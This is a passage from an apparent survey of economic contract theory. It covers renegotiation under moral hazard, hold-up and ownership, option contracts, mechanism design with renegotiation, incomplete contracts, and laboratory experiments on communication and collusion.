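Fudenberg and Tirole show that agents need not choose their effort at random, because small private differences in how much they dislike effort can produce the same pattern, with about 70 per cent preferring to work hard. When agents can choose any level of effort, the best contract leads to a range of levels, from the minimum to more than the principal would want under full commitment. For some agents who mind risk less than the one considered here, the principal may also pay more than is needed to hire them, because the extra pay allows a higher probability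 of hard work.

Fudenberg and Tirole think the theory may help explain executive pay. It predicts that managers who have made important long-term decisions can choose between safe and risky pay, and many firms did let managers convert bonuses into stock options. It also predicts that some managers' pay will not depend on how the firm performs after they leave. The evidence is only suggestive, and Fudenberg and Tirole call it a casual impression. Their theory also does not explain why firms treat managers who retire differently from those they dismiss.

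The loss from renegotiation arises because the principal does not know whether the agent worked. *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991) contrasts its own result with the finding that renegotiation lowers welfare when the principal gets no signal of effort beforehand. In the example, a principal who could see effort, but not prove it in court, could offer a guaranteed 500 to an agent who had worked and a guaranteed 320 to one who had shirked, which is exactly what the risky contract is worth to each. The agent would then have as much reason to work as before, and renegotiation would remove the risk.

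### A coin toss that only the agent sees

In the models of Dewatripont and of Fudenberg and Tirole, the party who would propose new terms hesitates because the other side has private information. Creating that uncertainty requires some prosperous firms to cut useful jobs and some agents to shirk. Attar and colleagues instead create it with a coin toss that is never needed if everyone behaves as expected. This device, which they call a self-revealing mechanism, lets the principal ensure that the agent works hard for the same payment as under full commitment.

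In the example, the original contract would work as follows:

1. The agent gets 625 for success or 256 for failure, unless the agent reports that the principal has tried to renegotiate.
2. After any new offer, and before answering it, the agent can make this report privately.
3. A fair coin toss then either doubles both payments in the original contract or halves them. Only the agent sees the result.
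4. The agent accepts or refuses the principal's offer.
5. If the agent refuses, the original contract applies, and the report and the toss become public so that a court can check the payment. If the agent accepts, the original contract ends and they stay secret.

Suppose the principal offers a guaranteed 510, which an agent who has worked hard prefers to the original terms. The agent does even better by reporting the offer before responding to it. If the toss halves the original payments, they are worth no more to the agent than a guaranteed 250, so the agent accepts the 510. If it doubles them, they are worth a guaranteed 1,000, so the agent refuses. The principal then pays 510 half the time and an average of 1,065.50 the other half, or about 788 overall. Making no offer would have cost 533.

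| Certain pay offered | Response of an agent who has worked hard | Principal's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, or up to 250 | keeps the original terms | 533 |
| Between 250 and 1,000 | reports it, and accepts only if the toss halved the original payments | 658 to 1,033 |
| More than 1,000 | accepts whatever the toss | more than 1,000 |

Every offer that the agent might accept makes the principal worse off, so the principal offers nothing and the agent has no reason to report. Still, the agent is indifferent between working and shirking, and also between reporting and staying silent when there has been no offer. The principal can break both ties by rewarding success slightly more and making the bad outcome of the toss slightly worse. Attar and colleagues use this adjustment to prove that the only equilibrium outcome is for the agent to work hard with certainty.

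The toss must stay hidden from the principal while the agent considers the offer. If the principal could see the report, it could make an offer that was attractive only to an agent who had not reported. Writing ordinary random payments into the contract would not help, because neither side would know the outcome when the agent answered the offer, so the agent could not use it to decide when to refuse. The toss must be disclosed later because a court cannot enforce payments that depend on a secret. Attar and colleagues show that a program on a blockchain could keep the toss secret and then disclose it.

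The principal might try to rush the agent into answering before the agent has made a report. In an earlier version, *Mediated Renegotiation* (2025), Attar and colleagues relied on the law of duress, which protects people's ability to take advice before they sign a changed contract. In the later version, they argue that the original contract gives the agent the right to report, which the principal cannot remove without the agent's consent.

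The basic design also assumes that a new contract completely replaces the old one. Otherwise, the principal could offer a side contract that brings the agent's pay to 510, but only if the original contract pays exactly 625 or 256. Reporting would forfeit this adjustment, so the agent would accept the side contract and stay silent. Attar and colleagues prevent this with a modified mechanism in which the payment after a failure is the same whatever the agent reports. With unlimited rounds of renegotiation, they use a coin toss between two certain payments, which leaves no risk for the parties to bargain away later. They prove that in this case it is an equilibrium for the agent to work hard with certainty, but not that it is the only equilibrium.

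The threat costs the principal nothing if it never makes an offer, but it must be able to pay twice the agreed amount if it does. The agent must also trust that the toss is fair and secret. Attar and colleagues see no particular obstacle to extending the idea to agents who have private information from the start, such as Laffont and Tirole's regulated firms, but they have not worked out that case in full. The idea does not carry over directly to a relationship with no commitment, because if the principal could withdraw the original contract without the agent's consent, the agent would have nothing to fall back on after refusing a new offer.

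## Theory of hold-up and of contracts that make use of renegotiation

Renegotiation can leave two parties worse off even when they hide nothing from each other. Suppose a supplier can spend 6 on tooling to make parts for one customer, and the tooling would raise their joint surplus by 10, for a net gain of 4. The supplier has to buy the tooling before the two settle on a price, and it cannot recover the 6 afterwards. If they then split the 10 equally, the supplier receives 5, less than it spent. It foresees this and does not buy the tooling. Economists call it hold-up when an investor loses part of the return on a sunk investment because the partner bargains for a share afterwards.

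Hold-up requires a relationship-specific investment, which is worth more with one partner than with anyone else. A supplier that could use the tooling just as well for other customers would have no reason to accept 5. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) mentions the dies that Fisher Body used to stamp car bodies for General Motors, and power plants built next to coal mines. Customers can also be held up, as in a 1954 Missouri case described by Holden and Malani. A foundry demanded a higher price halfway through a contract to supply castings for lawnmowers. The mower company had orders to fill and would have needed months to find another supplier, so it agreed.

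The customer could offer to pay for the tooling, but the supplier might take the 6 and buy something inferior. If payment depended on quality, the customer could deny that good tooling was good. Like the thief's identity in the warehouse, the quality is observable but not verifiable, so the two cannot write an enforceable contract to pay for it.

The buyer and supplier could instead agree on a price for the parts. If they knew exactly how many parts they would want, a binding order at a fixed price would solve the problem, because the supplier would keep all the savings from the tooling. But they usually don't know this when the supplier has to invest, so they will have good reasons to change the order later, and the supplier will have to bargain after all.

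### Ownership as a remedy

In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed that ownership could protect investments that contracts cannot. A contract leaves many decisions about an asset open, and the asset's owner gets to make them. Suppose the supplier owns the plant and could earn 4 from the tooling by serving somebody else. It then splits only the remaining 6 with its customer, so it expects 4 + 3 = 7 and buys the tooling, even though it never has to serve anybody else. If the customer owned the plant, the supplier could not take the tooling elsewhere and would expect 5 again.

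But the customer may also need to invest, and a supplier with a better alternative can claim more of the return on the customer's investments. The asset should therefore belong to the party whose investment matters most, as Hart (2011) summarises the theory in *Noncontractible Investments and Reference Points*. Partners who invest one after the other may be able to do better. Nöldeke and Schmidt, in *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, study joint ventures in which one partner owns the firm at first and the other may buy it later at a set price. The first partner has to invest enough to make the firm worth buying, and the second then keeps the full return on its own investment. In many cases both invest efficiently, even if they can renegotiate.

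Economists are still developing this theory. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) presents a new formal model of how parties choose among these three arrangements.

### Prices that either side can reopen

Hart and John Moore (1988) showed how hold-up can persist even when the parties agree on a price in advance. In their model, a court can tell whether trade took place but not who prevented it, so either party can refuse to trade without penalty. Suppose the agreed price is 10, the supplier's cost is 5, and the customer can invest to raise the value of the part from 8 to 12. If the value is 8, the customer will not pay 10. The supplier would rather sell at 8 than lose the sale, so the price falls to 8 and the customer gains nothing. If the value is 12, the customer pays 10 and gains 2. The investment is therefore worth 4 to the two together but only 2 to the customer.

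The supplier has a similar problem when its cost is above the price. The customer raises the price just enough to cover the cost, so the supplier gains nothing from lowering its cost unless the cost falls below the original price. Both therefore tend to invest too little. Low investment by one party can also discourage the other. In the version of the model that Georgiadis presents to students in *Module 12*, trade is worthwhile only if the customer's value turns out high and the supplier's cost turns out low, so the less one party invests, the less likely the other's investment is to pay off.

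Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, changed one assumption in this model, letting the court verify whether the supplier delivered, and got efficient investment by both parties. The contract can then give the supplier an option to deliver the part and collect 10. The customer can no longer refuse, so it pays 10 whether the part is worth 8 or 12 to it, and it keeps the full gain of 4 from its investment.

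The option price determines how much the supplier gains from investing. Suppose the supplier can reduce its cost from 11 to 9, and the part is equally likely to be worth 8 or 12 to the customer.

- If the part is worth 12, the two will trade at either cost, so the investment saves 2. The supplier gains only 1, because at a cost of 11 the customer would have raised the price to 11.
- If the part is worth 8, the supplier should not make it at either cost, so the investment saves nothing. But a supplier with a cost of 9 could still deliver and make a profit of 1, and the customer has to pay it 1 not to.

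The supplier's gain is too small in the first case and too large in the second, but it averages 1, which is what the investment is worth. A higher option price would make the supplier's incentive to invest too strong, and a lower one would make it too weak.

### Choosing where renegotiation starts

The option contract works because the parties know where renegotiation will start and what each will get from it. Other economists have tried to write both into the contract, an approach called renegotiation design. The contract sets a default outcome, which the parties get if renegotiation fails, and may also specify who makes the offers.

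Suppose the tooling saves the supplier 1 on every part it makes, and the customer will need either 5 parts or 15, with equal probability. The tooling saves 10 on average, as before. The customer can also buy equipment that saves it 1 on unloading each part. The two sign an order for 10 parts at a fixed price, knowing that they will almost certainly want to change it.

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey (1994) proposed giving one party all the bargaining power and protecting the other with the default. If the customer makes a single final offer, the supplier always earns exactly what it would have earned from the original order of 10 parts, so the tooling is worth exactly 10 to it. The customer keeps the rest, including the full saving from its own equipment, which is 5 or 15 depending on how many parts it needs. Each party's private return equals the joint return. Tai-Yeong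 Chung (1991) had proposed a similar contract in which the seller makes the final offer.

Edlin and Reichelstein doubt that anyone could enforce such a rule. If a court orders a supplier to deliver 5 units when 7 would be efficient, it usually won't stop the parties from agreeing on another 2. The party who is supposed to accept the final offer can therefore refuse it and hope for a better one. Aghion and his colleagues use penalties to make the parties follow the bargaining procedure, but courts might not enforce those either.

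Edlin and Reichelstein found that the parties may not need to control the bargaining. Suppose the parties split any gain from changing the order equally. If the customer needs 15 parts, the supplier keeps the full saving on the 10 in the order but only half the saving on the other 5, so the tooling earns it 12.5 instead of 15. Edlin and Reichelstein call this shortfall a holdup tax. If the customer needs only 5, it has to pay the supplier to cancel the rest. The supplier's right to deliver 10 is worth more when its costs are low, so the tooling earns it 7.5, although it saves only 5. The excess is a breach subsidy. The tax and the subsidy cancel out, so the tooling is worth 10 to the supplier on average. The same calculation applies to the customer's unloading equipment.

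An order for the average quantity works here however the supplier and customer divide the gains, as long as the division is the same in every case. They do not have to agree in advance on who will be the stronger bargainer. But the price has to be high enough that the supplier would always enforce the order, or low enough that the customer always would. Otherwise both might choose not to go to court, and the order would have no effect. An up-front payment can make such a price acceptable to both.

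This assumes that the court will order delivery, a remedy called specific performance. Courts more often award expectation damages, which let a party cancel if it pays the other enough to be as well off as if the contract had been carried out. If the customer cancels 5 of the 10 parts, the supplier receives its full profit on them, including what the tooling would have saved. The supplier now gets too large a subsidy, while the customer gets none. The table shows how much each party earns on average from its equipment under the two remedies. The efficient amount is 10.

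| Parts ordered | Supplier, specific performance | Customer, specific performance | Supplier, damages | Customer, damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8⅓ | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 10 |

With damages, an order for 8⅓ parts gives the supplier the right incentive and an order for 15 gives the customer the right one, but no single order does both. If only one party invests, either damages or specific performance can work. Edlin and Reichelstein therefore argue for wider use of specific performance. It is also easier for the court to apply, because the court needs to check only delivery and payment, rather than estimate what the victim lost.

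Their result for two investors requires each investment to save the same amount on every part, whether or not the customer needs that part. If the customer's equipment improved only the parts the customer could use, an order for 10 would earn the customer 8.75. Some goods cannot be divided, so Edlin and Reichelstein suggest that parties who would like to order half a table could make an order for a whole table depend on an unrelated event that has a 50 per cent chance of happening and that a court can verify.

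Businesses often sign fixed-price orders and revise them later, so part of this theory describes ordinary practice. The more elaborate designs are rare, but Holden and Malani don't think complexity is the main reason, because parties already accept more complicated arbitration procedures. They put more weight on the parties' limited information. To choose the right default, the supplier and the customer need a good estimate of what each investment will cost and save, and they often lack one when they sign.

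### Investments that benefit the other side

So far, each party's investment has lowered its own costs or raised its own value. Suppose the supplier instead spends 6 on improving quality, which makes each part worth 1 more to the customer. With no contract, the supplier still gets half of an average gain of 10. If the customer has ordered 10 parts at a fixed price, the supplier gets nothing for improving those. It gets half the improvement on any extra parts, but when the customer needs only 5, better quality makes the customer less eager to cancel, and the supplier loses as much as it gains when the customer needs extra parts. The order that gave the supplier the right incentive to cut costs therefore gives it no incentive to improve quality.

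Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, found that this problem extends well beyond fixed-price orders. When investments directly benefit the partner and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract may be no better for them than signing nothing and bargaining later.

Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2006), in *Can Coasean bargaining justify Pigouvian taxation?*, explain that an option contract fails for a related reason. Suppose a single part is worth 10 to the customer, or 20 if the supplier has spent 6 on quality, and the customer has an option to buy it at 20. With full commitment, the customer would use the option only if the supplier had invested, so the supplier would invest. But the customer can let the option lapse even after the supplier invests. The two then bargain over a part worth 20 and settle on a price of 10, compared with 5 without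 the investment. The supplier again gains only 5 from spending 6. Rosenkranz and Schmitz credit Eric Maskin and John Moore with proving in 1999 that no contract can induce the investment in this example when half the gain is less than the cost.

The result depends on the customer having some bargaining power. A supplier that could make one final offer would charge the full value of the part and so would invest, but the customer has the same reason as before to refuse the offer and keep negotiating. Rosenkranz and Schmitz show that a government could help by taxing the customer. It could tax a fixed sum at 50 per cent and let the customer deduct whatever it pays the supplier. Each unit paid would then cost the customer only half a unit, and equal bargaining would lead to a price of 20 for the better part and 10 for the worse one. The government would not need to know whether the supplier had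 invested, but it would have to know how the parties share their gains, since the right tax rate equals the customer's share. It would also have to prevent customers from overstating what they paid.

Hold-up may also be less severe if the parties can keep investing while they bargain. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, found that patient parties need not underinvest when they can do this. Suppose an investment costing the supplier 6 raises the surplus it shares with the customer from 20 to 30. If the supplier starts bargaining without having invested, the customer expects it to invest before the next round, when the customer would get half of 30, or 15. The customer therefore insists on nearly 15 now, which leaves the supplier little more than 5. The supplier prefers to invest immediately, because it would then get 15, or 9 after the cost of the investment.

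This reasoning does not help if the parties have nothing to share without the investment. The supplier would then spend 6 to get 5, so it would do better not to take part. Che and Sákovics therefore attribute the remaining inefficiency to a party's unwillingness to take part at a loss rather than to the sharing of the surplus itself.

### Contracts as reference points

Hart acknowledges a weakness in the theory of ownership. In the standard model, the parties could often do better with schemes that reward them for reporting what they know, yet nobody seems to use these. Partly for this reason, Hart and Moore proposed in 2008 that a contract also shapes what people think they deserve. People who regard a contract as fair do not feel entitled to anything outside it, but they may feel entitled to the best outcome it allows. Those who get less feel aggrieved and do their part less well in ways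 that a court cannot punish, which Hart and Moore call shading. A flexible contract leaves more room for such disappointment than a rigid one.

Hart applies this idea to a supplier that can invest in quality, and assumes that the parties do not renegotiate. Suppose the investment costs 6 and gives the supplier's product a 50 per cent chance of being worth 30 to the customer instead of 10. The parties' expected joint surplus is then 14 with the investment, net of its cost, and 10 without it. Suppose also that when an aggrieved party shades, it reduces the other party's payoff by 20 per cent of the shortfall that caused the grievance.

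| What the supplier may choose | Does it invest? | Expected loss from shading or lost trade | Joint surplus after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the price is fixed | no | none | 10 |
| A price of 10 or 30 | yes | 2 | 12 |
| A price of 10 or 25 | yes | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| The full quantity for 18, or 60 per cent of it for 6 | yes | 2 | 12 |

If the supplier can charge 30 for a good product, the customer resents not paying 10 and shades by 4. Capping the price at 25 reduces the shading to 3 and leaves the supplier just enough reason to invest. The last contract avoids shading because a customer with a good product is equally happy with either choice, but a customer with an ordinary product gets only 60 per cent of the full quantity. This contract is the best of the four if shading costs more than a quarter of the shortfall.

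The last contract is especially vulnerable to renegotiation, because both parties would gain from trading the other 40 per cent. Hart suggests that people may avoid reopening a contract because doing so opportunistically would cause still more resentment. If so, the prospect of resentment provides some of the commitment that the law does not. But it seems less likely to deter a change that would plainly help both parties.

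Ownership still matters in this theory. If the supplier owns an asset that gives it a good alternative when quality is high, the customer cannot feel entitled to a price at which the supplier would leave, so the customer has less to resent. The theory may also explain why people rarely use elaborate renegotiation designs, since a contract with many possible outcomes gives them many ways to be disappointed. The theory has some experimental support. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz found that option contracts increased investment that benefits the partner, although standard theory predicts that they would be useless.

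## Theory of mechanisms whose outcomes can be renegotiated

The reporting schemes that puzzled Hart are mechanisms, which are rules that turn the parties' messages into an outcome. They are meant to reveal facts that both parties know but a court cannot check.

In the earlier example, the part is worth 20 to the customer if the supplier has spent 6 on quality, and 10 otherwise. The contract could require each party to report the quality separately. If both report a good part, the customer buys it for 19. If both report an ordinary one, the price is 9. If the reports conflict, there is no trade and nobody pays. A party who expects the other to be honest then does best to be honest too, because by lying, the supplier would lose the sale and the customer would lose a gain of 1. The supplier earns 10 more for a good part, so it spends the 6.

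There is also an equilibrium in which both parties report that a good part is ordinary. This suits the customer, and the supplier gets 9, which is better than losing the sale by telling the truth. A mechanism implements a rule if all its equilibria produce what the rule prescribes. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) dealt with unwanted equilibria by having the parties move in stages. They concluded that in economic settings a mechanism with at most three stages can implement almost any rule, often even with just two parties.

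### How a penalty becomes a transfer

Refusing to trade after conflicting reports would be wasteful, because the supplier still has a part that the customer wants. If they renegotiate and split the gains from trade equally, the price is 10 for a good part or 5 for an ordinary one. When the part is good, the customer would therefore rather contradict the supplier and pay 10 than agree and pay 19.

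Adding a fine does not solve the problem. Suppose the supplier reports a good part and the customer reports an ordinary one. The court cannot tell who is lying, so it has to impose the same outcome whether the part is good or ordinary. Suppose the contract then cancels the trade and makes the customer pay the supplier t. After renegotiation, the customer will have paid t + 10 in total for a good part and t + 5 for an ordinary one.

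- To keep the customer honest about a good part, the agreed price for it can be at most t + 10.
- To keep the supplier honest about an ordinary part, the agreed price for that must be at least t + 5.

The two prices can therefore differ by at most 5, whatever t is, and the supplier will not spend 6 to earn 5. Raising t increases the penalty for a lying customer, but it increases the reward for a lying supplier by the same amount. Ordering the customer and supplier to trade at a set price after a conflict would be worse, because the customer would then pay the same for either part.

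*Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore, 1999) uses this reasoning to rule out every contract for such a case, including contracts with random outcomes. The limit of 5 comes from the equal split. If the supplier captured 70 per cent of any gain from bargaining, the prices could differ by 7 and the supplier would invest.

### A general test

Maskin and Moore's method works for any mechanism. They describe renegotiation as a function that takes an outcome and a state of the world and gives the outcome the parties will end up with. They assume that the parties can predict this result, that they leave no joint gains unused, and that nobody does worse than under the original outcome. The ordinary theory can then be applied, as if renegotiation were impossible, by replacing every outcome of the mechanism with its renegotiated version. The first two assumptions are deliberately unfavourable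 to the designer. If the parties expected bargaining to be wasteful or unpredictable, conflicting reports would hurt them more and so be easier to deter.

With two parties, the method shows that every mechanism must have, for each pair of states, an outcome that, once renegotiated, would not tempt the first party to lie in one state or the second party to lie in the other. In the example, no such outcome exists if the two prices are more than 5 apart. Meeting this condition is also enough if the parties are risk-neutral and care only about money and the value of the good. One party's gain is then always the other's loss, so all equilibria give the same payoffs, and the equilibrium in which both understate the quality is no longer a concern.

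Renegotiation can also hide a difference in preferences that the mechanism relies on. Suppose a builder and a client want to use plan A on dry ground and plan B on wet ground. The client prefers A to B on dry ground and B to A on wet ground, so they could let the client choose. But if on dry ground both prefer a third plan, C, to B, C is the client's favourite, and they would renegotiate from B to C, then the client will choose B on dry ground too, to get C. In contracts between buyers and sellers, Maskin and Moore find that the loss of effective punishments is typically the more serious problem.

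Three or more parties can often identify a liar by comparing their reports, so they do not need a punishment that hurts everyone. If they report simultaneously, the main condition is that an outcome that is right in one state must also be right in a second state unless, after allowing for renegotiation, some party likes it less relative to some alternative in the second state. Without such a change, nobody has a new reason to object to the outcome.

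Quality often varies by degrees instead of taking just two values. *The Mirrlees Approach to Mechanism Design with Renegotiation* (Segal and Whinston, 2002) analyses such cases by adapting James Mirrlees's 1971 method of examining how payoffs change with small changes in the state. In the example, the supplier gains half of each extra unit of value if the default is no trade, and nothing if the default is a sale at a fixed price. A complicated mechanism cannot move the supplier's share outside that range, and a default of trading a partial quantity can often achieve any share within it. Segal and Whinston use their method to find when simple contracts, such as a fixed order or an option that only one party controls, do as well as complicated ones.

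### Punishments that still hurt both parties

The negative result depends on the assumptions that every fine goes to the other party and that neither party minds risk. Maskin and Moore give a mechanism that works when either assumption fails. The supplier reports the part's quality. If it reports an ordinary part, the price is 10. If it reports a good one, the customer can either pay 20 or challenge the report. A challenge cancels the trade and costs the customer 12.5. The two are then free to bargain.

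A customer with a good part breaks even by paying 20 but would lose 2.5 by challenging, because bargaining would bring it only 10, so it pays. A customer with an ordinary part would lose 10 by paying and 7.5 by challenging, so it challenges. The supplier can earn 10 by honestly reporting an ordinary part. The supplier's payoff from a false claim depends on the form of the penalty.

| What a challenge costs the customer | What a false claim is worth to the supplier |
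|---|---|
| 12.5, paid to the supplier | 17.5 |
| 12.5, paid to an outsider | 5 |
| A coin toss for money that both parties dislike as much as losing 12.5 | −7.5 |

Paying the outsider keeps the supplier honest, and the outsider does not need to know anything about the part. But the outsider could promise the supplier 8 of the 12.5 in return for a false claim. The supplier would then get 13 instead of 10, and the outsider would keep 4.5. Maskin and Moore leave open whether a contract could rule out such collusion. In some standard models a contract can, even if the outsider is corruptible, provided that all three parties together can write any kind of contract that two of them could.

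The coin toss requires no outsider. The loser pays the winner, so neither gains on average, but both dislike the risk. The less they dislike it, the higher the stakes must be. Suppose each party's attitude to risk does not depend on its wealth. If each would pay 0.5 to avoid a coin toss for 10, the stakes must be about 51 for a part worth at most 20. If each would pay only 0.05, the stakes must be about 158. The toss also has to happen immediately, before the parties can agree to cancel it, and Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether this is feasible. The mechanisms of Attar and colleagues instead deter renegotiation by generating additional private information.

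### Trades that cannot wait

Maskin and Moore assume that a court can order trade once it has the reports. In practice, the supplier has to deliver and the customer has to accept, and they may have only one chance to do so. Watson (2007), in *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail*, includes these actions in the theory and finds that they affect what a contract can achieve.

Suppose the customer needs the part on a particular day and has an option to buy it at 15. The parties can renegotiate before that day, but if the customer refuses the part, they cannot trade later. A customer with a good part would lose 5 by refusing, so its threat to refuse is not credible and it pays 15. A customer with an ordinary part would refuse, so the two renegotiate beforehand and agree on a price of 5. The supplier earns 10 more for a good part and therefore invests. An option fails if the customer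 can let it lapse and bargain afterwards, so this solution suits perishable goods such as fresh fish better than durable goods such as machine tools.

Serrano (2004), in *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, criticised an earlier version of this theory. Serrano argued that contracts that let the parties choose their own actions can go beyond Maskin and Moore's limits only by allowing unwanted equilibria. In the example, these could arise if the supplier and the customer both had to turn up at the same time, because each might stay away if they expected the other to stay away.

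### Whether contracts have to be incomplete

Economists who study hold-up often assume that contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee or describe everything that might happen. But they also assume that the same parties can work out what their investments will earn. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) find these assumptions hard to reconcile, because people who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

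A customer may not know what kind of part it will need next year, but know that the right one will be worth 20. The contract can let the supplier describe a part when the time comes, and let the customer either buy it for 20 or refuse and pay nothing. The supplier then has an incentive to describe the right part. Maskin and Tirole extend this idea to much more general settings by using challenges and fines to deter false statements. When the mechanism works as intended, one party names a single action, the other accepts it, and nobody has to list the alternatives.

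The argument has an important exception. Suppose that careful work always produces a blue widget and careless work a red one, and that nobody cares about the colour. Parties who foresaw this could pay the worker for blue widgets and remove all the worker's risk. If they did not foresee it, they would have to base pay on quality, which depends partly on luck. They could not get truthful reports of the colour later, because by then the colour would not affect what anyone wanted. Maskin and Tirole point out that virtually all models of incomplete contracts leave out features of this kind.

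All this assumes that the parties cannot renegotiate. Ilya Segal (1999) and Hart and Moore's *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999) showed that if they can, a contract may become worthless as the number of possible goods grows. Suppose the customer will turn out to need a part that is worth 30 and costs the supplier 20 to make, or 10 if the supplier has spent 6 on tooling. If they knew the design in advance, a fixed-price order would let the supplier keep the full saving of 10. If the part could have any of thousands of designs, the contract has to let somebody choose later.

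A supplier with the right to choose could threaten to deliver a worthless imitation that costs nothing to make, and charge the customer extra for the right design. A customer with the right to choose could demand an absurdly expensive design and charge the supplier for dropping it. In both cases they bargain over the right design, and with an equal split the supplier gets only 5 from its tooling, as it would with no contract. The parties might guard against such threats if there were only a few designs, but this becomes harder as the number grows.

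The two sides disagree about renegotiation and risk more than about whether people can describe the future. Segal, like Hart and Moore, assumes that the parties cannot prevent renegotiation and are risk-neutral. Maskin and Tirole show that even with renegotiation, Segal's model allows a fully efficient contract if the parties are slightly risk-averse and can pay large fines. The fine for a false challenge is random, so it can hurt the payer badly without being attractive to the recipient. If both were risk-neutral, only the average fine would matter, and the recipient would gain whatever the payer lost. Hart objects that a party could insure itself against the random fine. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could prevent this by keeping the details of the randomising device to themselves.

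Maskin and Tirole also doubt that rational parties have to accept renegotiation. The parties could register their contract publicly and agree that either can collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. Each would then have a reason to inform on the other. Hart points out that the parties could trade through a middleman, since their deals with the middleman would be first contracts. Maskin and Tirole answer that the original contract could ban deals with outsiders after a breach. But a court would have to enforce the penalty even if both parties had agreed to drop it, and Cardozo's reasoning about clauses that forbid a change seems to apply to that agreement too.

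Maskin and Tirole argue convincingly that indescribable events are not enough to explain incomplete contracts. They do not claim that people could easily use their mechanisms, and they accept that renegotiation is pervasive in practice. They suspect that a better explanation will require a theory of limited rationality. In a survey of the field, Tirole (1999) noted some economists' concern that there was no agreed way of modelling incomplete contracts, like the one developed in the 1970s for hidden effort and hidden information.

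Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, suggest why parties might leave events out of a contract even when they can easily foresee and describe them. A clause about one event gives the parties less to argue about if that event happens, but it also creates a reference point that can make negotiation harder if it does not. For example, if a contract sets a high price for snow clearance in a severe winter, the contractor may feel entitled to a similar price in a mild one.

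### Doubts about bargaining and about what others know

Maskin and Moore's method requires renegotiation to have a single predictable result. Robert Evans (2008) instead modelled it as bargaining that can go on indefinitely and may have several equilibria. In Evans's contract, one party sets the terms of trade and the other has a permanent option to trade on them. The parties can then expect the bargaining to favour someone who has invested and to go badly for someone who has not. This makes efficient investment possible even where Segal, and Che and Hausch, had found contracts to be of little or no use, but only if the parties expect the right equilibrium.

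Zvika Neeman and Gregory Pavlov (2013) were more cautious and looked for mechanisms that would survive many different renegotiation procedures, which is a demanding standard. In the example of the part worth 10 or 20, the procedure might give the customer all the gains from bargaining after a conflict. A contract that had to survive this possibility could not pay the supplier anything extra for a good part.

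Philippe Aghion and co-authors showed in 2012 that mechanisms with stages are also sensitive to small doubts about what the other party knows. Suppose the supplier knows the quality for certain, while the customer misjudges one part in a hundred. If the supplier always told the truth, a customer who thought the part was ordinary but heard that it was good would conclude that it had misjudged the part, and would pay 20 without a challenge. But then a supplier with an ordinary part would claim that it was good. The supplier therefore cannot always be honest in equilibrium, although the mechanism would keep it honest if the customer never made a mistake.

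## Laboratory experiments on cooperation and renegotiation

In Ray's two-round game, players who can talk between the rounds always forgive a cheat, so neither has a reason to cooperate. Experimenters can test this reasoning because they control when people may talk. They can see whether people agree to drop a punishment that hurts them both, and whether they cheat because they expect to be forgiven. So far, the evidence that people forgive is much stronger than the evidence that forgiveness destroys cooperation.

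### Messages between the stages

In an early experiment on price-fixing, *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007), pairs of people repeatedly set prices as rival firms, and the cost of sending a message varied from nothing to a high fee. Players who had to pay sent fewer messages, but they charged higher prices and their agreements were more stable. Wengström (2007), in *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk*, suggests that a fee discourages players from talking their way out of a price war, which makes the threat of one credible. But people may also take a message more seriously when the sender has paid for it. The theory does not clearly predict the result, since Andersson and Wengström had shown that renegotiation makes little difference when prices come in discrete steps.

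In *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2012) designed a two-stage game in which players could sustain cooperation in the first stage by threatening a punishment in the second that would hurt both. Some pairs could exchange non-binding messages only before the game, while others could also do so between the stages. Sending or receiving a message before the game made people significantly more likely to cooperate if they could not talk again, but this effect was significantly weaker if they could. In his thesis, Wengström also reports less first-stage cooperation among players who could talk between the stages, but describes this as only "some support" for the theory. People seem to have put less trust in early messages when they knew that both sides could later change their minds.

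### A game in which forgiveness should end collusion

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found the opposite. In their game, two players choose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. If both choose high in the first period, each earns 60 points. If one switches to medium, that player earns 114 and the other loses 24. In the second period, if both choose the same price, neither can gain by changing only their own. Each earns 120 if both choose high, 90 if both choose medium and 30 if both choose low. The table shows total payoffs when one player cheats on an agreement to choose high in the first period.

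| What happens | Cheat's total | Other player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats, then both choose high | 180 | 180 |
| One cheats, then both choose high | 234 | 96 |
| One cheats, then both choose medium | 204 | 66 |
| One cheats, then both choose low | 144 | 6 |

Only the low price is a harsh enough punishment to deter cheating, and it hurts the victim as much as the cheater. If the two players can talk after the first period, both would rather choose the high price. A player who foresees this expects to earn 234 from cheating, so nobody should collude.

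The subjects, 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University, played the two-period game up to 20 times, with a new partner each time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86 per cent chose the low price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then gave five groups different ways to communicate.

| Communication in rounds 11–20 | Subjects | Choice of the high price in the first period |
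|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | almost none |
| Menu of messages about first-period prices | 68 | rose at first, then almost disappeared |
| Menu that also covered second-period prices | 74 | rose at first, then fell to 12 per cent |
| Free chat before the game | 64 | fell until round 17, then recovered to 72 per cent |
| Free chat before the game and between the periods | 76 | high and steady throughout |

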